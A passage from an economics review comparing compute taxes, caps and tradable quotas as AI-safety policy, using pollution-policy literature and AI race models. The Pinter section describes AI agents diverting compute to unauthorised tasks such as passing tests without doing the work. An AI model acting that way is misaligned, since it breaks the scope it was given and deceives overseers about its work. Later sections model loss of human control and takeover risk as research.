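Kolstad (2010), in *Regulatory Choice with Pollution and Innovation*, studies an outside inventor with a perfect patent. If the policy fixes how much pollution firms must cut, they need the invention for that whole amount, and the inventor can charge them everything it saves. Under a tax, firms cut less when the licence fee is higher, so the inventor charges a lower fee and leaves firms some of the savings. Kolstad finds that either policy can still produce the ideal amount of innovation if the government accounts for the invention when it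 sets the tax or the required cut.

Laboratories look more like the inventors in Fischer and colleagues' model, because they develop training methods for their own use. Few laboratories are at the frontier, and their findings leak. In a pollution market, those conditions would favour auctioned permits as a way to encourage innovation. *Incentives to invest in abatement technology* adds that when some firms are large enough to influence the permit price, trading can lead more firms to adopt a new technology than a tax would.

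### When firms choose the kind of technology

Research can also change how strongly a firm reacts to later events. Mendelsohn (1984), in *Endogenous technical change and environmental regulation*, added research spending to Weitzman's model and found that firms facing a price overreact to surprises, doing too much or too little research depending on the direction of the surprise. Under a quantity rule, their research stays closer to the efficient level. A plausible reason is that a firm under a tax does more of whatever has become cheap, which makes further improvements in it more valuable, while a fixed quantity prevents this feedback.

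Krysiak (2008), in *Prices vs. quantities: The effects on technology choice*, found that firms under a price also choose the wrong kind of technology from society's point of view, and that the government can't correct this by adjusting the price. This makes the case for quantities stronger than Weitzman's comparison of slopes suggests.

Storrøsten (2012), in *Prices vs. quantities: Technology choice, uncertainty and welfare*, explains why. A flexible technology lets a firm change its emissions quickly when conditions change. Suppose the harm from one more unit of emissions rises by 2 with each unit, and a flexible technology makes emissions swing by 5 units above and below their average. The swings raise expected harm by 25, because high emissions add more harm than low emissions avoid. A firm under a constant tax pays the same bill on average, so it ignores this added harm. Permits prevent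 it by holding total emissions steady.

Krysiak found that firms choose more flexible technology under a price than under permits. Storrøsten argues that either policy can lead to the more flexible technology when demand for the firm's product varies. They agree that permits lead to the better choice of technology.

The compute equivalent might be a laboratory that signs contracts letting it triple its rented compute within weeks of a breakthrough. Under a tax, it would weigh the cost of those contracts against its own profit from a sudden expansion. If the danger is greatest during a sudden expansion, the public would want the laboratory to sign fewer of these contracts than it would choose to. An industry-wide quota would limit total compute but wouldn't stop one laboratory from buying enough permits to expand suddenly.

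### Governments that tighten the rules afterwards

An invention also changes how large a cut in emissions the government wants. If every unit of emissions does harm of 20, the best cut is 10 units with the old equipment and 20 with the device. A government that required 10 will be tempted to require 20. Each firm's cost then rises from 100 to 200, so the firm loses 100 when it expected to gain 50. A firm that expects the government to do this has a good reason not to adopt the device. The tax avoids this problem in this example because the right rate is still 20.

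Competition helps because a small firm can't stop the government from tightening by refusing to adopt. If the government cuts the number of permits until their price returns to 20, a firm is better off buying the device as long as it costs less than 100, even though the industry would have been better off without it. When there are only a few firms, each knows that its choice affects the rules. Requate reports that Kennedy and Laplante (1999) found too little adoption under permits and too much under taxes in such an industry, if each extra unit of emissions does more harm than the last and the government adjusts its policy after firms adopt. Firms adopt too much under taxes because they hope for a lower rate.

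Governments may also be tempted to loosen policy. Requate describes a model by Laffont and Tirole in which an inventor develops a technology that eliminates pollution. Firms can buy either a permit or the technology, so the inventor can never charge more than the permit price. If the government sets that price after the research is finished, the inventor earns nothing, so an inventor who foresees this does no research. Laffont and Tirole propose that the government sign a contract before the research begins to buy the invention at an agreed price. In *Prices vs quantities for the development of clean technologies*, Montero (2010) addresses the same temptation to revise policy and considers auctioned permits combined with subsidies for firms that adopt the new technology.

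In Requate's own model, the best policy is a schedule of taxes announced in advance, with one rate if research succeeds and another if it fails. (On this subject even the summaries conflict. Kolstad writes that Denicolò's 1999 paper found taxes and permits equivalent when the government commits itself before the research, and Requate writes that it found them equivalent when the government waits until afterwards.)

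For compute, the government's temptation to tighten the cap could be useful. A government that wants to hold capability steady doesn't want to encourage methods that save compute, and a cap that shrinks as efficiency rises removes most of the profit from them, though not all. Suppose that each of four laboratories has a cap of 80 units of compute, and one of them learns to get 25% more from every chip. Total effective compute rises by about 6%, so the government cuts every cap to about 75. The discoverer is still well ahead, with effective compute of about 94 to its rivals' 75. If the method leaks to all three rivals, the caps fall to 64 and each laboratory's effective compute returns to 80. The discoverer would do best to hide the method from both its rivals and the government, since its cap would then stay at 80 and its effective compute would be 100.

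### Saving compute is different from saving pollution

A pollution tax falls on the harm itself, so a firm can lower its bill only by doing less harm. A compute tax falls on an input, and the harm depends on what the laboratory makes with that input. A method that saves compute lets the laboratory make more with the same amount.

*Market-based instruments and technology choices* (Calel, 2011) provides the closest parallel in environmental economics. It separates end-of-pipe technologies, such as filters that clean exhaust gases without changing production, from technologies that lower the emissions caused by each unit of input. A filter always reduces the firm's emissions, and a higher price on emissions makes it more worthwhile. The second kind of technology can increase emissions, because if a high price has already made a firm cut production, a cleaner process makes it profitable to expand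 again, and the expansion can outweigh the saving.

Whether this happens with compute depends on how strongly laboratories respond to cheaper effective compute. Let *e* be the elasticity of their demand, so that a 1% fall in the cost of effective compute raises the amount they want by about *e*%. Suppose a new method multiplies efficiency by *A*. Under a tax, the price of a chip-hour stays the same, so a unit of effective compute costs 1/*A* of what it did. Laboratories can use as many chip-hours as they like, so effective compute is multiplied by *A*^*e*. Under a cap that still binds, physical compute can't change, so effective compute is multiplied by *A*.

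The table shows the result for a method that triples efficiency, when the tax and the cap initially allow the same amount of compute. It also shows the method's value to a laboratory, as a percentage of the laboratory's original compute bill. That bill includes the tax or, where there is no tax, the shadow price or permit price.

| | *e* = 0.5 | *e* = 1 | *e* = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective compute under a tax | × 1.7 | × 3 | × 5.2 |
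| Effective compute under a cap | × 3 | × 3 | × 3 |
| Physical compute under a tax | × 0.6 | × 1 | × 1.7 |
| Value of the method under a tax | 85% | 110% | 146% |
| Value under the laboratory's own cap | 67% | 110% | 133% |
| Value to the last adopter under tradable quotas | 49% | 110% | 122% |

The ranking of the two policies reverses when the elasticity *e* is 1. Above that, laboratories respond to better methods by buying more chips, which a cap prevents but a tax doesn't. Below it, they need fewer chips than before, so physical compute falls under the tax, while under a tight cap they still use all they are allowed. The hypothetical laboratory with fixed budgets has an elasticity of 1 because it spends the same amount whatever the price, so the two policies rank equally for it.

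The results in the left-hand column hold only under a very heavy policy. If *e* is 0.5, tripling efficiency cuts what laboratories would pay for one more chip-hour to a third. A cap therefore still binds only if they were paying, or would have paid, more than three times the market price before the invention, which means a tax of more than twice the price of compute. With a 25% tax and a matching cap, the cap stops binding after the invention. Effective compute then rises by a factor of 1.9 under the cap and 1.7 under the tax, so the tax is still slightly tighter.

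The calculation assumes that everybody gets the new method and that chip makers can supply more chips at the same price. Chip makers probably can't do that within a few months. If the supply of chips is fixed, extra demand only raises their price, and effective compute grows by the same factor of 3 under the tax or the cap. The difference between the two policies would appear over years, as companies build factories and data centres.

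Determining whether the elasticity is above or below 1 would be difficult. Laboratories have bought far more compute as their methods improved, as they would if the elasticity were high, but investors' growing enthusiasm for AI could have caused the same purchases even without better methods. The elasticity could also differ between uses. A laboratory may have a nearly fixed amount of work for its customer-service models but an almost unlimited number of research experiments it would like to run.

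In the lower half of the table, the three policies rank in the same order as in the pollution example, where the gains were 100, 50 and 25. The gain from the invention is largest under the tax, smaller under the individual cap and smallest for the last buyer of quotas, except at *e* = 1, where all three are equal. A strong reward for innovation is usually an argument for a pollution policy, but it counts against the tax when a government is trying to slow capability.

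A higher tax can weaken that reward as well as strengthen it, although expensive compute is usually expected to make laboratories work harder on efficiency. Calel shows that a price on emissions can reduce a firm's incentive to become more efficient, because a firm that has shrunk has less production to improve. In this calculation, a 25% compute tax makes an efficient method about 12% more valuable if *e* is 0.5, and about 11% less valuable if *e* is 1.5. Efficiency research also uses compute, so the tax raises its cost in either case.

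An invention can also raise the price of compute quotas, whereas in the pollution example it halved the permit price. Suppose that compute costs 1, a quota costs another 0.25, and *e* is 1.5. After efficiency triples, laboratories want more chips than the quotas allow, and the quota price rises to about 0.80. A large laboratory that buys quotas at auction would then lose by letting its method spread, because its own quotas would become more expensive. In the pollution case, the inventor instead saved on its own permits, which put auctioned permits ahead when there were few firms.

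A price ceiling would also work badly. If the government had promised to sell extra quotas at 0.50, an advance in algorithms would trigger those sales, and physical compute would expand just as each unit became more powerful.

### Inventions that make AI safer

Suppose a government taxes coal because burning it releases sulphur. Power stations will burn less coal, but they gain nothing by installing a filter that removes the sulphur, because they pay the same tax on every tonne. A compute tax likewise doesn't reward safety inventions. If each unit of compute does expected harm of 4 to outsiders, and a new alignment method halves that, a laboratory using 80 units does 160 less expected harm but pays the same tax. A cap or a quota gives it no credit for the reduction either.

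A charge on the harm itself would have saved the laboratory 160. A government can measure sulphur with a meter in the chimney, but it has no comparable way to measure the risk of a catastrophe. It could charge a lower rate for models that pass safety tests, which would reward laboratories for passing the tests and, to the extent that the tests are good, for making the models safer.

A compute tax gives laboratories a reason to improve their safety methods, since they pay for the compute that safety research uses, but they have a much bigger reason to improve their capability methods. For the imaginary laboratory, with its budgets of 50 for capability and 5 for safety, a method that halves the compute needed for capability research is worth 25, and the same improvement for safety research is worth 2.5. With fixed budgets, a tax of 0.25 changes neither figure. Under a safety compute floor,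 the safety method might be worth even less, because the laboratory would still have to use the required share of its compute for safety even if its safety research needed only half as much.

The obvious remedy is to pay for safety research directly. *The Environment and Directed Technical Change* (Acemoglu, Aghion, Bursztyn and Hémous, 2012) makes the best-known case for combining a tax with research subsidies. In its model, researchers choose between improving clean and dirty technologies, building on earlier work. If the dirty technology has a head start, it offers the larger market and attracts most of the research, so its lead grows. A carbon tax makes pollution more expensive, and a research subsidy shifts researchers to clean technology. Without the subsidy, the tax would have to be higher than the pollution alone justifies, which would reduce current production more than necessary.

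For AI, this means restraining compute with a tax or cap and paying separately for safety research. In the earlier example, a unit of safety compute cost the laboratory 1 and saved it only 0.8, so the laboratory would buy the unit only if a subsidy exceeded 0.2. If a compute tax of 0.25 also applied to safety work, the subsidy would have to exceed 0.45. As with a tax exemption, laboratories would have a reason to relabel capability work as safety work.

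Economists disagree somewhat about how much such subsidies add. According to Requate, Parry (1998) found that imitation doesn't by itself justify research subsidies, because the loss it causes under an emissions tax need not be large. A later paper by Parry, Pizer and Fischer found that the benefit from new pollution technology is often small compared with the benefit from making good use of existing technology. That second finding may not hold for AI. It depends on existing methods being able to solve most of the problem at some price, and nobody has shown this for aligning models much more capable than today's.

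Acemoglu and colleagues' argument also requires clean and dirty energy to be close substitutes. Once solar power is cheap enough, people stop buying coal, and the government can eventually withdraw the subsidy. If the two technologies are complements, meaning people use them together, better clean technology increases demand for the dirty one. In that case, only an end to growth prevents disaster in the model. Safety and capability research are probably closer to complements. Customers will trust a safer model with more work, which makes a more powerful version worth building. A subsidy for safety research could therefore increase the demand for compute that the tax or cap is meant to restrain.

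## Models of competing developers facing a compute price or limit

Frontier laboratories are racing one another, and a laboratory that fears losing has a reason to move compute from safety to capability research. More expensive compute could ease or worsen that pressure, depending mainly on how much harder safety becomes as performance rises.

### A race with a shared disaster

*Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) examines how compute prices affect safety when developers compete. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), a later model of the race between developers, cites that paper and calls the trade-off between compute and safety a familiar mechanism.

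Each developer buys compute at a price *r* per unit and divides it between *x* units for safety and *y* units for performance. Its performance is

*p* = *B* *y*^*β*,

where *B* is the developer's productivity and *β* measures how quickly performance grows with compute. If *β* is 0.5, four times the compute gives twice the performance. Its safety is

*s* = *A* *x*^*α* *p*^(−*θ*),

where *A* and *α* play the same roles for safety research. The last term is the safety-performance trade-off. If *θ* is 1, doubling performance halves safety unless the developer adds safety compute. A negative *θ* would mean that better systems are easier to make safe. This could happen with products such as self-driving cars, which few people will buy unless they are both capable and safe.

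The number *s* is the odds that a developer doesn't cause a disaster. Odds of 19 to 1 mean a 95% chance of safety. In the main version of the model, the developers' risks are independent, so the chance that two such developers both avoid disaster is 0.95 × 0.95, or about 90%. In another version, only the winner of the race can cause a disaster.

A developer's chance of winning equals its share of total performance, so one that performs twice as well as its only rival wins two-thirds of the time. The winner gets a prize worth 1. If there is a disaster, the prize is destroyed and every developer loses *d*. Each developer weighs its chance of collecting the prize against its expected loss from a disaster and its compute bill, and ignores any harm to the public.

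Jensen and colleagues found no general formula for the outcome, so they solved the model numerically. Their program starts with a guess at each developer's purchases, calculates each developer's best response to the others, and repeats this until the answers stop changing. The result is a Nash equilibrium, in which no developer can gain by changing only its own plans. They tested their claims at many parameter values but did not prove them.

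### When more expensive compute makes the race safer

According to their first claim, a higher price for compute makes identical developers safer if and only if *θ* is greater than *α*/*β*. The reason becomes clear when the two production functions are combined:

*s* = (*A*/*B*^*θ*) *x*^*α* *y*^(−*θβ*).

If a developer multiplies both *x* and *y* by *c*, its odds of safety change by a factor of *c*^(*α* − *θβ*). When *θβ* is greater than *α*, this exponent is negative, and buying less of both kinds of compute makes the developer safer. (A sentence in the paper's introduction puts the condition the other way round, but the formal claim, the abstract and the equations all agree with the version here.)

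Suppose *α* and *β* are both 0.5, so the threshold is *θ* = 1, and developers halve both kinds of compute. The odds of safety then rise by about 41% if *θ* is 2 and fall by about 16% if *θ* is 0.5.

Developers wouldn't cut both kinds equally, though. With two identical developers, the conditions for each one's best choice are

*x* = *σα*(½ + *d*) / [(1 + *s*)*r*]

*y* = *σβ*[¼ − *θ*(½ + *d*)/(1 + *s*)] / *r*,

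where *σ* is the chance of no disaster. These equations confirm the first claim as long as *α* is no more than ½ and *θ* isn't negative. They also imply that developers put a smaller share of their compute into safety as the odds improve, because there is less danger left to remove.

The table applies these equations to a doubling of the price. In each case both developers start with odds of 19 to 1, and each would lose as much from a disaster as the prize is worth (*d* = 1).

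| *θ* | What doubles in price | Odds of safety | Chance of disaster | Safety compute | Capability compute | Safety share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Nothing | 19 | 9.8% | – | – | 43% |
| 2 | All compute | 21.5 | 8.7% | −55% | −41% | 36% |
| 2 | Capability compute only | 24.8 | 7.6% | −21% | −32% | 47% |
| 0.5 | Nothing | 19 | 9.8% | – | – | 26% |
| 0.5 | All compute | 16.9 | 10.9% | −45% | −52% | 29% |
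| 0.5 | Capability compute only | 21.3 | 8.8% | −9% | −49% | 38% |

When the price of all compute doubles, developers buy about half as much, but the chance of disaster changes by only about one percentage point. The odds of disaster rise by 13% or fall by 11%, a smaller change than an even cut produces.

A general compute tax lowers the share of compute going to safety from 43% to 36% in the case where it improves safety, and raises the share from 26% to 29% in the case where it makes safety worse. A regulator who judged the tax by that share would therefore reach the wrong conclusion in both cases.

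The policy question therefore depends on *θ*, and there is little evidence about its value. Jensen and colleagues cite a 2022 finding that helpful and harmless language models improve at similar rates as they grow, and take this as a sign that cheaper compute might sometimes increase safety. But the finding was about model size, not compute, and a chatbot's harmless answers may be weak evidence of whether a much more capable system can be controlled.

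The model also leaves out time. Developers choose once and the race ends, so a high compute price can't give safety researchers more years to work. If more time would help their research, the model understates the benefit of slowing down.

### The same race under a cap or quotas

Jensen and colleagues considered only prices, but their model can also include a cap. Suppose *θ* is 2, compute costs 1, and the government limits each developer to 53% of the compute it would otherwise use. One more unit is then worth 2 to the developer, so the cap has a shadow price of 1. The developer divides its compute just as it would if a tax had doubled the price, and the odds of safety rise to 21.5. Tradable quotas have the same effect, because identical developers have no reason to trade and the quota price settles at 1. Whether a cap or quota on all compute helps or harms safety therefore depends, as with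 a tax, on whether *θ* is above or below *α*/*β*.

Exempting safety compute changes that condition, because if only capability compute becomes more expensive, safety improves whenever *θ* is above zero. At *θ* = 0.5 in the table, the exemption turns an 11% fall in the odds into a 12% rise. A cap on capability compute alone would have the same effect. Whether the policy exempts safety research therefore matters more here than whether it is a tax or a cap, although an exemption gives developers a reason to relabel capability work as safety research.

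The instruments give different results when developers differ. Suppose *θ* is 2 and one developer pays 0.8 per unit of compute, perhaps because it owns its data centres, while its rival pays 1.6. Equal caps at the level just described would keep the two even. If they can trade quotas adding up to the same total, the quota price settles at about 0.86 and the developer with cheaper compute uses over 40% more than its rival. A tax of 0.86 would have the same result. But the chance of disaster differs by less than a tenth of a percentage point between equal caps and trading, both here and at *θ* = 0.5. In this model, the right to trade affects who leads the race much more than it affects safety, at least while the gap is moderate.

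A tax and a cap differ more when technology improves. Suppose *θ* is 2 and a new method doubles the capability that developers get from each chip but does nothing for safety research. If a tax had raised the odds to 24.8 by doubling the price of capability compute, the method cancels the tax's effect and the odds fall back to 19. If a cap had raised the odds to 24.8, it stops binding and the odds fall to about 15.5, the same as with no policy.

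This is the case discussed earlier in which demand for effective compute has an elasticity below 1, and a tax keeps more of its effect than a cap as methods improve. At *θ* = 0.5 the elasticity is close to 1, and both policies leave the odds at about 19. The low elasticities come from assuming a fixed prize. If more powerful models were worth more, developers would want more compute as their methods improved, and the cap could do better.

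### A permit market without a race

Bornstein and Bedi (2026), in *AI Cap-and-Trade*, model tradable quotas intended to reduce emissions and help small companies and academics compete. Their scheme covers only inference (running finished models for customers) because they think a cap that also covered training would damage research.

In their model, a company wants to reduce its model's error, which falls as it uses more compute. The error is 1 divided by compute raised to the power *k*. If each operation costs *a*, their first theorem says that the company uses

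(*k*/*a*)^(1/(*k*+1))

operations a year. Their second theorem adds a permit price *b*, and the company then uses

(*k*/(*a* + *b*))^(1/(*k*+1)).

The permit price adds to the cost of compute, as a tax would, no matter how many free permits the company receives. If *k* is 1 and both *a* and *b* are 0.01, the company cuts its compute use from 10 units to about 7.1. Bornstein and Bedi conclude that companies always use less compute under cap-and-trade than without it.

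That conclusion assumes that permits have a positive price. If every company is identical and receives 10 permits, each wants to sell 2.9 of them at a price of 0.01, but nobody wants to buy, so the price falls to zero. The price reaches 0.01 only if the government issues about 7.1 permits per company. This also weakens the paper's finding that the scheme can leave companies better off. A company gains if it sells 2.9 spare permits at 0.01, but identical companies all lose if the market has to clear. Real companies differ, so some could still profit from selling permits.

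The proposed method of giving out permits may also fail to produce a fixed cap. A company would receive permits in proportion to the number of operations it performs, multiplied by a benchmark for electricity per operation. If the government used recent operations for this calculation, as the European carbon market uses recent output, a company could earn more permits next year by computing more this year. The scheme would then limit electricity per operation more than it limits total compute.

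The model also assumes that the elasticity of demand is 1/(*k* + 1), which is always below 1. In the model, more efficient methods therefore always reduce the compute a company wants. Bornstein and Bedi attribute such methods at the Chinese developer DeepSeek to a scarcity of chips.

The company's objective includes no term for safety or for a rival. The theorems therefore show that a permit price reduces compute, as expected, but not whether it reduces danger. Because the scheme exempts training, it would also make capability research cheaper relative to serving customers, much like the token tax discussed earlier.

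### Cheaper compute for one developer

A government could also subsidise compute for a developer it trusts. In the model of Jensen and colleagues, a large enough subsidy to one developer makes disaster almost impossible, provided that developers lose something in a disaster. The rival can hardly compete, so the subsidised developer no longer needs to hurry and can spend its cheap compute on safety. This result depends on the prize being fixed. A developer that valued a more powerful model for its own sake might keep improving performance even without a serious rival.

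A smaller subsidy makes the favoured developer less safe if the trade-off between safety and performance is steep, for the same reason that cheaper compute makes identical developers less safe. Safety improves only once the subsidy is so large that the rival is no longer a serious competitor.

The effect of a subsidy also depends on which developer receives it. In one example, one developer is twice as productive as the other, and the subsidised developer pays half price. When the trade-off is fairly steep, subsidising the leader is better than subsidising the laggard, because a wider gap reduces the pressure on the leader. When it is steeper still, giving no subsidy is best. When the trade-off is slight and each developer can cause a disaster, subsidising the laggard is better, because a wider gap would push the laggard to cut corners.

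The most surprising result arises when one developer is somewhat more careful than its rival. Suppose *θ* is 2 and the other values are as in the table, except that the careful developer would lose 2 in a disaster and its rival would lose 1. The model then gives these results for three policies.

| Who pays half price | Careful developer's odds | Rival's odds | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
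| Nobody | 27.3 | 19.3 | 8.3% |
| Careful developer | 25.5 | 18.8 | 8.6% |
| Rival | 27.5 | 18.3 | 8.5% |

Subsidising the careful developer's compute makes both that developer and its rival less safe. The careful developer uses some of the subsidised compute to improve performance, which makes safety harder, and the rival cuts corners to keep up. If the rival gets the subsidy instead, the careful developer hardly changes its behaviour because it has too much to lose. The differences between the policies are small, but subsidising the careful developer ranks last, even though it is the intuitive choice.

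Jensen and colleagues found this pattern at many but not all parameter values. They also considered a second kind of carefulness, in which developers disagree about how hard safety is to achieve. If only the winner can cause a disaster and one developer thinks safety is almost trivial, subsidising the other is better. This result does not hold if each developer can cause a disaster.

In a plain-language summary, *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, Jensen says that changing prices alone doesn't look like an especially promising way to improve safety. He thinks it would probably be much better to make the price depend on conduct, for example with a discount for developers that pass a safety audit.

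### Rewards and penalties for conduct

*Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2021) studies such incentives in a model where two developers race over many rounds for a large prize. A safe developer pays a cost and moves more slowly, while an unsafe one risks a disaster that wipes out its gains. Developers copy strategies that have done well for others.

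Suppose unsafe developers move 1.5 times as fast. In the time that a safe race takes, they complete 1.5 races. If each race has a 30% chance of disaster, they expect to keep 1.5 × 0.7, or 1.05 prizes, slightly more than the one prize from racing safely. So unsafe development is better for the developers as a group when the risk is below about 33%. Above about 78%, developers choose safety without any intervention. Between these levels, they would all be better off racing safely, but they race unsafely because a developer that chose safety alone would lose.

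In that middle range, penalties that slow unsafe developers usually work better than rewards that speed up safe ones. Rewards do better only when they take a lot from the giver but help the recipient even more. At low risk, strong penalties, unlike rewards, suppress unsafe development that was worth having. Han and colleagues therefore recommend rewards when the level of risk is unknown and penalties when it is clearly high.

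Jensen and colleagues describe these incentives as government taxes and subsidies, but in the paper they come from rival developers. A safe developer gives up some of its own speed to help another safe developer or to slow an unsafe one, perhaps by reporting it or refusing to collaborate with it. The results may not carry over to a tax, because a government that imposes one loses little speed and raises money.

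The warning about over-regulation also depends on the model's assumption that a disaster harms only the developers that took the risk. In the 30% example, unsafe racing gains 0.05 of a prize but causes 0.45 disasters in the same time. If each disaster also harmed the public by more than a ninth of the prize's value, this harm would outweigh the gain, and the apparent over-regulation would be justified.

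The two papers reach different conclusions about subsidies mainly because in one, rewards go only to a developer that has just acted safely, while in Jensen and colleagues' model, a chosen developer gets half-price compute whatever it does next.

### A safety floor that lowers safety

A minimum safety requirement can fail even when everyone obeys it. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models a company that builds a general-purpose AI and a specialist that adapts it for one use. The company first sets the product's level of safety, and the specialist can then raise it. The two share the revenue, which rises with safety.

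In one example, the specialist has to reach a safety level of 0.49. If the companies share the revenue equally, each would invest 0.25 without regulation, for a total of 0.5. With the requirement, the builder can invest nothing, because the specialist has to make up the difference before it can sell anything, and the final level is 0.49. The builder's profit rises from about 0.19 to 0.25, and the specialist's falls from about 0.19 to almost nothing. With the same equal split, any required level between 0.375 and 0.5 lowers safety, by up to a quarter.

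Floors on both companies can work much better. If the builder has to reach 0.5 and the specialist 1, safety doubles and each company's profit rises to 0.25. Each company is willing to invest more if it can rely on the other to do the same, and the law provides that assurance.

In these examples, companies invest only in safety, but both the 2025 paper and the published version, *The backfiring effect of weak AI safety regulation* (2026), also cover companies that invest in both safety and performance. Backfiring still occurs across a wide range of cases, but only when the floor is no higher than the safety level the companies would have reached anyway. It never occurs when the law applies only to the builder.

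The effect depends on the specialist being able to replace the builder's safety work, which is plausible for filters that block harmful answers but less so for hidden goals that a model acquired in training. Laufer and colleagues warn that their model is too abstract to guide a choice between policies such as taxation and liability. The closest lesson for a safety compute floor is that a weak requirement on companies that adapt models could lead frontier laboratories to do less safety work.

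### Charges when AI agents misuse compute

In all these models, people decide how much effort goes into safety. Pinter (2026), in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, assumes instead that firms hand their compute to AI agents and can't fully control its use. The agents divert some of it to tasks the firms didn't authorise, such as passing a test without doing the work. As agents across the economy divert more compute, a loss that destroys part of everyone's output becomes more likely.

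The agents also care about profits, so they divert less when useful work is more valuable. If every firm adds compute, compute becomes less scarce and wages rise, which makes useful work less profitable and encourages diversion. Each firm ignores both this effect and its own contribution to the common risk. Firms therefore install too much compute, provided the feedback from risk to diversion isn't too strong. In one illustration, they install 1 unit when 0.86 would be best. A charge on capacity could correct this.

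With two industries, the same charge can increase diversion. In Pinter's example, consumers use software and devices together, and agents divert 61% of the compute in software but only 0.25% in devices. A small charge on compute in the device industry leads to fewer devices, so software becomes relatively plentiful and its price falls. Useful software work then pays less, and the agents there divert more. Total diversion rises and welfare falls. A charge on compute in the software industry, or an equal charge on both, lowers total diversion and raises welfare.

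Less diversion doesn't always mean less risk, because some kinds of misuse are more dangerous than others. Suppose an expansion of the device industry reduces diversion in software by 3 units and adds 1 unit in devices, so total diversion falls by 2. If a diverted unit in devices is ten times as dangerous as one in software, risk still rises, because the added unit is as dangerous as 10 software units and only 3 were removed. Pinter finds a case like this, although welfare still improves because the economy produces more. A compute charge meant to reduce risk would have to account for such differences, as proposals for risk-weighted permits try to do.

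These cross-industry effects depend on how easily customers can replace one product with the other. If substitution is easy enough, expanding one industry no longer reduces total diversion, and cutting compute in an industry where agents divert some of it raises welfare again. The benefits are also small in the main example, where an equal charge of 10% of the average cost of installing another unit is worth as much as a 0.047% increase in consumption. Pinter chose the numbers for illustration and says that setting separate rates in practice would require precise calibration.

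Firms in the model can also pay for verification, such as hidden tests that make it harder for agents to get credit for fake work. If all firms simply verify more, welfare may fall, because useful production expands and pushes up wages. But if they move a little spending from compute to verification, diversion falls and welfare rises. Taxing capability compute while exempting safety compute has a similar result in the race model, although the danger comes from different actors in the two models.

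## Simulations of rules on how laboratories divide their compute

Most of the race models leave out the time that safety research takes. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, simulates a laboratory month by month to study who should give up compute when a government wants more safety research. Three companion papers use the same simulation for other questions. All four are preprints from November 2026 by one economist, who used AI software to check the algebra and write the code. Their main inputs are judgments about the future, and the results show what follows from those judgments, not whether they are right.

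### How the simulation works

The simulated laboratory starts with the imaginary laboratory's split of 50% for capability research, 5% for safety research and 45% for customers. Its total compute, *K*, doubles every six months. The simulation begins when AI can do all of the company's software engineering, and ends when AI outperforms top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Gan calls the time in between the takeoff period. A capability index, *F*, rises from 0 to 1 over the period, at the pace

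pace = *φ*(*F*) × √(*xK*),

where *x* is the share of compute that goes to capability research. Because of the square root, four times the research compute only doubles the pace. The factor *φ*(*F*) rises tenfold over the period, because better models speed up research. The laboratory therefore takes about 15 months to get halfway and only 3 more to finish.

Safety research builds a stock of knowledge, *S*, which grows each month by

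0.086 × [½ + ½√(*s*/5%)],

where *s* is the share of compute that goes to safety research. Half of the usual learning needs no compute of its own, such as what the laboratory learns by studying models already in use. With the usual 5% share, a month of safety research removes about 8% of all later danger. Putting every chip into safety research makes learning only 2.7 times as fast.

The danger in the model is an irreversible loss of human control over AI. The hazard is the rate per month at which this happens if it hasn't happened yet:

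hazard = [*h*(*F*) + *k*(*F*) × pace] × e^(−*S*).

The first term, *h*, is the danger from a model of a given capability being in use for a month. The second is the danger from each step to a stronger model. A slower laboratory eventually takes the same steps and spends more months exposed to the first danger, but it has more safety knowledge when it reaches each level of capability. If the hazard adds up to *H* over the whole period, the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−*H*).

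The key numbers come from a worked example in *How to pace the US frontier* by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The group assumes that a full-speed takeoff would last 18 months and carry a 75% chance of an irreversible AI takeover. It also assumes that outside assessors, backed by a legal limit on risk, could reduce that chance to around 40% while the United States stayed ahead of China. The group offers these figures "for the sake of example" and says it is highly uncertain about the speed of takeoff and the difficulty of alignment.

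Gan uses the 40% figure to infer how productive safety research is. He or she assumes that the same reduction would come from a 12-month pause at the start, during which safety research continues and total compute stays constant. A year of safety knowledge then has to cut the cumulative hazard after the pause from 1.39 to 0.49. The pause itself adds about 0.02, for a total of 0.51, which corresponds to a 40% probability. But the AI Futures Project was describing a system of risk assessments, so Gan's estimate for safety research depends on an interpretation that the group didn't make.

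Other forecasts of the danger are lower. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) cites a 25% estimate for AI takeover by 2100 from the forecasting group Samotsvety. It also cites surveys of AI researchers with medians of 5% to 10%.

### Whether customers or capability research should pay

More compute for safety has to come from customers or from capability research. Taking it from customers doesn't delay new capabilities, but customers get less service in the meantime. Taking it from capability research delays progress by about 0.11 months for each percentage point moved. The delay gives safety knowledge more time to build up, so compute from this source cuts the hazard about 25% more than compute from customers. But customers wait longer for better models and for the compute that capability research would release at the end of the takeoff period.

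The second kind of waiting determines which source of safety compute reduces the hazard more per unit of lost service. If customers could use all the released compute, taking safety compute from them cuts the hazard by 0.084 per unit, compared with 0.062 when it comes from capability research. If they could use none of it, the figure for capability research rises to 0.111. The two sources break even when customers would use 63.5% of all compute after the takeoff period. If customers would use more than that, the extra safety compute should come from them, but if they would use less, capability research should contribute too.

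In the main comparison, customers may lose at most 11.5% of the service they would have received during the takeoff period, or about two months' worth. Within that limit, a constant safety share can be 14.8% of compute, which lowers the risk of catastrophe from 75% to 58%. Doing more of the safety work early lowers the risk to 51% with the same loss of service. In that case, safety research starts with more than a third of all compute, and its share falls back to 5% by the time the laboratory is halfway to the final capability level. Early safety work takes little service away from customers because the laboratory then has less compute and weaker models, and the knowledge gained reduces the risk at almost every later stage. If the risk at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, doing more of the safety work early lowers it to 14%.

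The 63.5% threshold can shift substantially when one assumption changes, as the table shows. A threshold above 100% means that capability research is the cheaper source no matter how much compute customers could use.

| Assumption | Threshold |
|---|---|
| Main case | 63.5% |
| Capability research starts with 65% of compute | 97.4% |
| Capability research starts with 35% of compute | 46.6% |
| The pace of research is proportional to compute | 41.1% |
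| Nine-tenths of usual safety learning needs no compute | 116.0% |
| Safety research is a tenth as productive | 38.2% |
| Customers may lose 34.5% of their service | 106.5% |
| Each extra unit of service loses value faster (fourth root instead of square root) | 239.9% |
| Takeoff lasts 36 months | 60.9% |

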